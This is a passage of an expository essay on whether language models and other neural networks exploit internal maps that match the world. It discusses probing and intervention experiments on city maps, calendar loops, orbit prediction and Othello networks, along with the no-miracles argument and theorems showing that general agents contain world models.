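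This network compares two cities to give one answer, but a network need not use its states this way. Honeybees perform similar dances for similar directions, so the relations among dances mirror the relations among directions. Yet a bee that follows a dance doesn't compare it with any other, and Shea concludes that bees use what each dance indicates but not the relations among dances. The map that Gurnee and Tegmark found in language models could be similar, since they assembled it from thousands of separate runs, each with one place name. A model might use its activation for Oslo when the text is about Oslo, but never use that activation's distance from the one for Sydney. Asking the model which of two cities is further north would be a better test, because it might compare the two activations to answer.

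### Place cells in rodents

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, like Williams, take their main biological example from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each active mainly when the animal is in one location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate each other, so the pattern of links among the cells mirrors the distances between the locations.

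In several models of how rats plan, the animal uses this match before it sets off. Activity spreads from cell to cell while the rat stays still, and the rat then takes the route with the shortest sequence of cells to the food. If the cells for two places on opposite sides of a wall were strongly linked, the shortest sequence would lead through the wall, and the rat would waste time trying to follow it. If these models are right, the closeness of the match helps explain how quickly the rat finds food.

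In 2020 Robinson and colleagues used light to activate small groups of place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. When they activated cells for the place where the mice usually got a reward, the mice tended to lick for the reward even though they were somewhere else.

This is strong evidence that the behaviour of mice depends on which place cells are active. But the licking doesn't require any relation among the cells, because a mouse could have learned to lick whenever the cells for the rewarded place are active, just as a bee responds to a single dance. To test whether the match matters, an experiment would have to change how closely the links among cells mirror distances, then measure whether the animals choose better or worse routes.

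### A step from country to capital

There is some evidence that language models respond to relations among their activations. At each layer, a part of the model called the feed-forward network computes a vector and adds it to the current activation. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied this step in GPT2-Medium, an early language model. They gave it a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. After every layer, they checked which word the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. The feed-forward step at layer 19 changed that word from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

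They saved the vector that the step had added and used it in a different context. The new prompts repeated three random words and a country, such as "table mug free China", with nothing to suggest that anyone wanted a capital. When they put the saved vector in place of the feed-forward outputs at layers 18 to 23, "Beijing" became the most likely next word. So the same step seems to lead from more than one country to its capital:

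Warsaw − Poland ≈ Beijing − China

where each name stands for the activation that produces it.

The effect was uneven across 248 countries and territories. The capital's typical rank among possible next words improved from about 10th to 3rd, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, compared with only about 20% for US states. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, perhaps because its training text seldom mentioned them.

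Williams takes the experiment as a hint of causal sensitivity and conjectures that the model might work out the step from "France" to "Paris" in the prompt, then apply the same step to "Poland". If so, a relation between two activations would be an input to its processing. The experiment doesn't show this, since the model could have learned a fixed step for capitals during training and used the France example only as a cue. The experiment also doesn't bear on success relevance, because Merullo and colleagues didn't vary how closely the steps matched the real pairs of countries and capitals.

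### Moving cities on the internal map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, did vary a match. They trained a probe to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then gave the model prompts that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". At layer 12 they adjusted the activation for the city's name in 80 small steps. If L is the probe's error and h is the activation, the steps were

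h ← h − ∂L/∂h, to bring the decoded position closer to the true one

h ← h + ∂L/∂h, to take it further away

Bringing the positions closer raised the model's accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, a tiny but statistically reliable gain. Moving them further away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates could help only a little. That would fit the expectation that a closer match helps only up to a point.

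The collapse is hard to interpret because the two procedures can move the activation by very different amounts. Steps towards the true position get smaller as the error shrinks, but nothing limits the steps away from it. Suppose each step changes the error by 5%. After 80 steps, an error of 1,000 km would shrink to about 17 km if the steps went towards the true position, but grow to about 50,000 km if they went away from it, which is more than the distance around the earth. Later layers may not be able to process an activation at all once it has moved that far.

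Another of their tests counts somewhat against this explanation. They trained a classifier to guess a city's country from the model's final layer. Its accuracy fell when they changed the activations in steps away from the city's true position, but not when they changed them randomly. However, the later layers may respond more strongly to changes along the probe's directions than to random ones. The paper reports no such comparison for the model's own next-word predictions.

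They also moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but Japan still scored highest. The decoded coordinates therefore had some effect, though the classifier was probably relying mainly on other information about Tokyo.

### The octopus and the text

GPT-Neo receives and produces only text, so how could a match with the world explain its success? Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, which Williams retells, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them in the other's place. Its replies may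 be convincing, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal "coconut" with them.

A structure can match something it has had no contact with, so the octopus's internal states could mirror the layout of an island it has never visited. But for this structural correspondence to count as representation, the octopus must also exploit it. If the octopus's task is to send likely signals, it isn't obvious why a match with the island should matter.

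Williams replies that the match could matter as a means to an end. Suppose the castaway has described many walks around the island and now asks how long a new one would take. An octopus whose internal states formed a map of the island could work out a sensible answer, and a better map would bring that answer closer to a human partner's. The match with the island would then help to explain the octopus's success with signals.

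But the octopus might succeed using statistics alone, such as which numbers tend to occur with which place names. The rival explanation of the maps in language models is likewise that they match the world only as a side effect of matching text.

The side effect can be large. Suppose the distances among a model's activations have a correlation of 0.9 with some measure of how place names occur together, and that this measure has a correlation of 0.8 with real distances. It follows mathematically that the activations correlate with real distances by at least

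0.9 × 0.8 − √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.46

even if real distances play no part in explaining what the model does. Shea's theory rules out this sort of match as a basis for content, just as it rules out the shadow on the frog's retina.

With this rival explanation in mind, Williams makes two criticisms of the experiment on GPT-Neo. First, GPT-Neo had only learned to predict text. If its training determines its task, as in Shea's account of task functions, researchers should measure its success by how probable its answers are as text, but Chen and colleagues measured whether it named the correct country. Second, they deliberately varied only the match with real positions. Moving the activation for Paris away from the true coordinates may also have moved it away from the activations for other names that often occur near the word "France", so the loss of accuracy could have come from disrupting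 the match with the text.

### Australia has two candidates

To decide between the two explanations, Williams proposes changing each match separately and comparing the effects. This requires cases in which the world and the text differ. Paris is both the capital of France and the city that people most often mention with it. But the capital of Australia is Canberra, and texts about Australia probably mention Sydney more often. (Similarly, the capital of Nigeria is Abuja, but texts probably mention Lagos more.)

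Researchers could edit a layer so that the step from each country leads more exactly to its capital or, in a separate experiment, to the city that occurs most often with the country's name. Neither edit would change France's step much, but the first would move Australia's towards Canberra and the second would move it towards Sydney. If the model exploits a match with real capitals, there should be a layer where tightening that match helps more than tightening the match with the text, and where loosening it does more harm.

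What counts as helping depends on the model's task. Suppose 100 passages contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and 80 continue with "Canberra" and 20, by mistake, with "Sydney". The table gives invented results for four versions of a model. The loss works as it does for probes, so it is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next in the passages.

| Version of the model | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss |
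|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 bits |
| Closer match with capitals | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| Very close match with capitals | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.34 bits |
| Closer match with mentions | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.49 bits |

If the task is to give true answers, the model does better the closer the match with capitals. A closer match also helps at first if the task is to predict text, but a very close one makes the predictions worse because the model no longer allows for the writers' mistakes. So, as Williams points out, the two standards could lead to different conclusions about which match the model exploits.

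The experiment can also mislead if the edit supplies the answer. Changing one of the last layers so that the model writes "Canberra" would improve its answers about Australia regardless of what it normally relies on. It would be better to edit an earlier layer and ask questions that depend on the capital indirectly, such as where the Australian parliament meets.

A harder problem is specifying which text statistics the rival explanation relies on. A crude measure, such as how often two names occur together, favours Sydney. But in the invented passages, "Canberra" is the word that usually follows "the capital of Australia is". Statistics that take more context into account tend to match the facts more closely, which leaves fewer cases where the two differ. Williams isn't suggesting that models memorise the frequency of every sequence of words, so the rival explanation concerns simpler associations.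 The experiment could rule out a particular association of this kind, but not every pattern in the text at once.

### Steering along a curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides newer evidence about causal sensitivity. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at one layer for each correct answer. The seven averages lay in calendar order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

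They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the probability the model gave each day. Along the curve, the probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. On average, the outputs along straight lines were 2.8 times as far from the outputs the model produces without intervention as the outputs along the curves were.

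Part of this result follows from the method. The curve passes through the average activation for each day, so moving along it from Monday to Thursday will come close to the activations that normally produce "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A test in the opposite direction is therefore more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the path they found fitted the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The distances among activations seem to matter as well as their order. For ages, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with how much the outputs differed, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance.

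This is good evidence that the model's output depends on relations among its activations. It doesn't establish success relevance, because it compares the activations only with the model's own outputs. A model that placed Friday between Monday and Tuesday in both would pass the same comparison. To test whether success depends on the match, researchers could bend the loop so that it matches the calendar more or less closely and count the correct answers. Even then, the loop might represent patterns in the text instead of the calendar, since *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derived the circle of months from how often words occur together.

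### Structures given in the prompt

One way to rule out associations a model learned in training is to give it a new structure in the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid. They then moved at random between neighbouring squares and listed the word on each. Once the list was long enough, models' activations began to mirror the grid, with words from nearby squares closer together.

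But four open models (three versions of Gemma 3, and OLMo 2) made little use of this match. Lepori and colleagues followed the list with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. Most scores were low, and even on the four-by-four grid accuracy reached only about 40%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule. The words' activations also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the list, so information about the grid seems to have been mostly missing where the models needed it.

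When the models continued the list immediately, they usually chose a permitted next word, so they could use the grid for that purpose. But when the list was in the user's message and the models had to give the next word in their reply, they often failed, although their activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases. Some leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

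The prompt makes a large difference to these failures. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 worked examples before the question. Each example had its own list and its own assignment of words to squares, so the models couldn't copy the answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, but in the Qwen3 models studied most closely, the match did not measurably improve. A probe could tell which words were neighbours about as well as it could without the examples.

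The change seems to have been in how much the models used the information about the grid. Matsutani and colleagues found that erasing this information from the activations lowered the probability of the correct answer more than changes of the same size in unrelated directions did. The difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples. They caution that this explains only part of the improvement, since the models may also have learned shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely words.

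The erasure experiment comes closer to a test of success relevance than steering along a curve does, because the grid determines which answers are correct. However, it removes the match instead of varying it by degrees. It also can't distinguish a match with the grid from a match with the statistics of the prompt, because two words are neighbours on the grid exactly when one can follow the other in the list. Researchers could distinguish the two with a list that never steps between two particular neighbouring squares. The list would then contain no direct evidence that those squares are neighbours, but their positions relative to all the others would still imply it. A model that exploits a match with the grid should treat the two words as neighbours, whereas one that relies only on which words follow each other should not.

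## Whether successful prediction implies a match with the world

Testing whether a network exploits a match with the world is hard, so one might argue from the network's success alone. If it predicts new cases very well, perhaps its internal states must match the world in some way. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar argument about scientific theories.

### The no-miracles argument

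Nobody can see an electron, yet theories about electrons predict the results of experiments very accurately. In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this success would be a miracle unless such theories were at least approximately true. Philosophers call this conclusion scientific realism, the view that our best theories are roughly true and that the unseen things they describe exist.

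Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply a version of the argument to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

1. Well-trained networks predict new cases very accurately, in tasks from classifying images to writing code.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal states and computations didn't at least roughly correspond to things and laws in the training data, and so in the natural world.
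3. We should prefer an ordinary explanation to a miracle.
4. So the internal states do roughly correspond to things in the world.

They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer, and the activations also pass tests by intervention. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly describe what the network does.

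Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, point out that neural networks predict well although nobody can interpret their internal states. This challenges realism because it suggests that good prediction may not require a description of what exists.

The second premise includes a step from the training data to the natural world, and this step can fail. The X-ray feature successfully predicted pneumonia because it matched the scanner mark in the images, not the disease.

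The argument also needs an assumption about how common matching networks are. Suppose 90% of networks whose states match the world predict well, and only 10% of the others do. If half of all networks match, then 90% of the successful ones do. But if only one network in a hundred matches, the share among successful networks is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to a version of the argument by the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids this problem. It starts from how often theories in a field succeed. In the example, if half of all networks predict well, then half must match the world, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If only 12% predict well, then 2.5% match, and the share among the successful ones is about 19%. However, this calculation assumes that few networks succeed without a match, which a critic of the argument would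 deny.

Bas van Fraassen argued that the success of science is no surprise because scientists discard theories that fail. Training similarly adjusts a network's parameters until it predicts well. This explains why we end up with a successful network, but not what lets that network succeed on cases outside its training data.

### Epicycles

The standard objection to the no-miracles argument is that some theories have predicted well while being wrong about what exists. In the second century, Ptolemy described each planet as moving around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle centred near the earth. For over a thousand years, astronomers used this system to predict the planets' positions, but no planet moves on an epicycle.

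Realists usually reply that only the parts of a theory that do the predictive work need to be right. Ptolemy's account of Mars is a good example. The position of Mars as seen from the earth is

(position of Mars relative to the sun) − (position of the earth relative to the sun)

Mars and the earth both go around the sun in near-circles, so Mars's motion as seen from the earth combines a large circular motion with a smaller one that takes a year. The radius of Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars was 0.658 times that of the large circle it moved along, and the radius of the earth's orbit is 0.656 times that of Mars's orbit. The ratio Ptolemy used in his predictions therefore matched something real, though not what he thought it matched.

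The reply is easier to apply to neural networks than to old theories, because researchers can ablate a feature and see whether the predictions get worse. Historians have to decide, often with hindsight, which parts of a theory its predictions depended on. But the reply also weakens the conclusion to, at most, the claim that the parts the predictions depend on match something that helps with those predictions. Someone who labelled Ptolemy's ratio "size of the epicycle" would have found a part that the predictions depended on, but misdescribed it.

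How extensively a model must match the world to predict successfully also depends on what it is predicting. The most impressive scientific predictions concern new kinds of phenomena, such as Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight by a particular amount. A network's test cases, however, usually come from the same source as its training data, so predicting them correctly requires a less extensive match.

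### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which allowed very accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of force and motion that also apply to many other things, such as tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's laws.

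Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and turned the planets' coordinates into tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed each planet stayed in place.

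To find out what the network had learned, they tested how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. Any learner has to favour some patterns over others when the examples fit many of them, and this tendency is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, though unlike an ordinary probe it never reads the activations. It has four steps:

1. Specify the possible states of the system, and a rule φ that gives the state φ(x) for each input x.
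2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset D, and record its prediction m_D(x) for other inputs.
4. Check whether the predictions depend on the state.

Suppose the input is a list of moves by a counter on a short track, and the state is the counter's position. "Right, right, left" and "right" both take the counter from square 1 to square 2. If the network generalises by position, every copy of it should give these two inputs the same output, whichever dataset that copy was trained on.

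When the outputs are 0 or 1, two scores summarise the results. The first measures how far the network respects states, and the second how far it distinguishes them:

respecting = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. Both measures are needed because a network that gave every input the same output would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any.

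An orbit's state is continuous and consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues measured how similar the transformer's predictions for two inputs were across 100 datasets, and compared the result with that of a model given the true states. The transformer did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

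They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When they gave it the true forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples of the results they got five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and never Newton's. A simple method that was given the true states led to the right law every time.

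The strange formulas are probably what such a search returns when no simple law fits, so they aren't evidence that the network computes anything like them. The orbits also contain almost no information about the planet's mass, which may explain the network's failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again did not recover Newton's law.

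These results are good evidence that the network doesn't generalise to new tasks as someone who knew Newton's laws would. They are weaker evidence that none of its features match forces, because further training on a small dataset may fail to use information in the activations.

In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, received ten force values for each orbit in their prompts and had to fill in the rest. They mostly did badly too, but the prompts didn't label the numbers as forces, and today's models are much stronger.

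### Legal moves without the whole board

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on two simpler systems. One was a track like the one in the example, which they call a lattice, with two to five positions. The other was Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. The networks' top predictions were always legal on the five-position track and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello.

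The table gives the scores for two kinds of network, with and without this training on moves. The lattice has five positions.

| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
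| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

On the lattice, training improved three of the four scores. In Othello, the untrained transformer matched the trained one at respecting states and was better at distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the trained networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

Their other results make this conclusion doubtful for Othello. They trained the networks to identify which player had more tiles on the board. The transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. So it had learned something about the board that helped with a new task.

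Vafa and colleagues report that a combined score from the probe correlates with accuracy on three tasks like this one, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better combined scores tended to be less accurate.

One likely reason is that the probe gives each board a random label. Two boards that differ by a single tile are as likely to have different labels as two that have nothing in common. A network that represented every square correctly, but tended to give similar boards similar outputs, would therefore score lower for failing to distinguish them.

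The networks' mistakes are informative, however. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong and still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They then split the distinguishing score into two, for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind of pair and 0.63 on the second, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. This suggests that the networks partly group boards by which moves are legal, although boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. (Other researchers have tested more directly whether an Othello network uses an internal board, by intervening on it.)

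If a network only has to predict legal moves, this grouping is enough at any one step. On a five-square track, for example, squares 2 and 3 allow the same moves. The difference matters after a step to the left, because the counter can move left again only if it started on square 3. But a network with access to the whole list of moves could compute this then, without having distinguished the two squares earlier. So even perfect prediction doesn't require the network to keep track of the full state at every step.

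### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed to learn Newton's laws. They identified three helpful inductive biases that it lacked.

The first was spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token with a random initial vector, so the network started with no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were adjacent. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the coordinates from the learned vectors, and R² was only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit ended up in four fuzzy clouds.

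In small experiments with points moving back and forth along a line, they found that the error of such a map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Liu and colleagues consider a poor map fatal to learning the law of gravity, because the force depends on distance. But the orbit network made extremely accurate predictions, so it must have had better information about positions than the linear probes recovered from its token vectors.

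Using the coordinates directly, without bins, avoids this problem but lets errors build up. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The second missing bias was therefore stability. Liu and colleagues supplied it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used coordinates directly were more accurate than those that used bins, at every amount of data tested.

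These changes still didn't lead the network to Newton's laws. The third bias was temporal locality, meaning that the next position depends only on the very recent past. If **r**(t) is the planet's position at time t, and the step Δt is short, then Newton's laws give

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM Δt² **r**(t) / |**r**(t)|³

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. If GM is known, two positions are enough. So Liu and colleagues limited the network's context length, which is the number of past positions it can see.

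They then trained linear probes on activations throughout the network and reported the best R² for each quantity. With a context length of 2, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the orbit with about 0.9. With a context length of 100, they recovered the force with only about 0.9, but the ellipse's length, width and orientation with about 0.998. The change between these two lengths was gradual. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a short context computes forces, as Newton would, while one with a long context fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler would.

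This explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues only measured how well these quantities can be decoded and didn't intervene on any of them. An R² of 0.9 also means that each network clearly has some information about both. In their data, GM is always 1, so the force per unit of mass is a fixed function of the planet's current position, which is part of the input.

Researchers could test whether the short-context network uses the force by changing its activation so that the decoded force doubles. At a distance of 1 from the sun, with the time step of 0.2, gravity moves the planet's next position 0.2² = 0.04 closer to the sun. If the network uses the force, its predicted position should therefore move another 0.04 closer. For the long-context network, they could increase the decoded width of the ellipse and check whether the predicted path becomes wider.

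The recipe also wouldn't work unchanged for the original orbits, where the suns had different masses. The network would need at least a third position to calculate how strongly the sun pulls.

### Which structure a network matches

If interventions confirmed that the long-context network uses the shape of the orbit and no feature that matches the force, its features would still match something real, since planets do move in near-ellipses, and that match would explain the network's success. But the features wouldn't match the forces that cause the planets to move that way. The claim that a network "matches the world" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which structure the network matches.

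Better prediction doesn't guarantee a match with the deeper structure either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks with long contexts predicted more accurately than those with short ones, but their activations matched forces less closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long-context networks were more accurate because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Someone who used the no-miracles argument to conclude that the most accurate network had found the law of gravity would have picked a network with the weaker match to forces.

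The difference would matter in new situations. If a second star passed through a solar system, the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse, but a network that computed forces could in principle add the two stars' pulls together. Liu and colleagues expect a network that has learned the underlying mechanism to do better in such cases, though they didn't test this. They conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a real model of the world, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that it is not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

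The no-miracles argument is therefore more convincing when it concerns a specific structure and a range of tasks that would be hard to do without that structure. A network could predict orbits around a single star without any features that match forces. If it used the same few features to predict orbits, tides and the paths of spacecraft, its success would be much harder to explain unless some of those features matched forces.

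### Models that follow from competence

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for an agent that acts in an environment to achieve goals, success on enough tasks requires a match with the world. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The paper defines a "world model" as any estimate of these probabilities whose error stays within some bound, whether or not the agent uses it.

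Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the full state, and its choice is completely determined by its goal and what has happened so far.
- For every goal with up to n stages (where n is more than 1), the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer."

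It follows that anyone who can observe what the agent does when given different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P on the right is short for P(s′|s,a). For example, suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. If the agent handles goals with up to 101 stages and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. If it handles goals with up to 1,001 stages, the error is at most about 0.02.

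In the proof, the agent must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times, and if it presses the right, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. The table gives the chances of success.

| r | Left button (at most r) | Right button (more than r) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
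| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best agent switches from right to left when r reaches 3, from which an observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. An agent that sometimes chooses badly may switch a little too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent knows about rare events. If the door opened only 1% of the time, the error for goals with up to 101 stages could be about 0.015. That is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's behaviour might be compatible with a door that never opens.

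Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The Othello networks similarly had to predict only the next move, which didn't require the whole board.

Real agents rarely meet the third assumption, because they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent violated the assumption, but a simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

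This result is more precise than the no-miracles argument because it specifies the structure, defines success and limits the error. But it recovers the model from behaviour without locating any feature. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that a world model exists in the agent's policy (the rule that links situations and goals to actions), not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem's conditions.

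No single activation in a neural network has to contain the probability that the door opens. To choose a button when r is 2, the network only needs to compute that the right-hand one is better. An observer gets the 30% by combining many such choices. So the theorem gives interpretability researchers a reason to expect that the information is somewhere in the network, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect that they will find a feature for it.

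The theorem also takes the states as given, so it leaves open whether the right description of a planet includes the force on it. The orbit network comes close to having a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, since it predicts the next positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues were looking for a different structure, so the two papers don't conflict.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe the full state, provided that δ is less than one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, an agent in complete darkness couldn't tell whether the door had opened, but its choices would still reveal how often the door opens.

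Cifuentes's explanation is that after choosing a button, an optimal agent can act at random until it has pulled the lever often enough, because it isn't penalised for taking a long time. It only has to get the first choice right, and that choice depends only on the odds. The goals also refer to what actually happens to the door, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the door.

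## The Othello network tested against each standard

The board game Othello, which Vafa and colleagues also used, is a small world in which researchers can apply all of these standards to one network. Black and White place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc must trap an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter squares far from the new disc.

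Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order the players filled them, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It never received a board or the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow outside a window that hears the players call out their moves, never sees the board, and eventually starts calling out legal moves itself.

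On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. They used linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small networks with one hidden layer. They also trained a network on about 110,000 games between human experts. The table gives each kind of probe's error rate at its best layer.

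| Network | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probes predicted the board much more accurately from the trained networks than from the untrained one, so their accuracy didn't come only from computing the board from the list of moves. But the linear probes were only slightly more accurate on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

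Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probe had done poorly because of the property it was trained to detect. They kept the linear probe but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer, above the nonlinear probe's 98.7%. The new labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each.

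A short calculation explains why the old labels failed. Let p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". A disc is black if p × m is 1 and white if it is −1. If the activations contain p and m separately, a linear probe can compute only a score of the form

ap + bm + c

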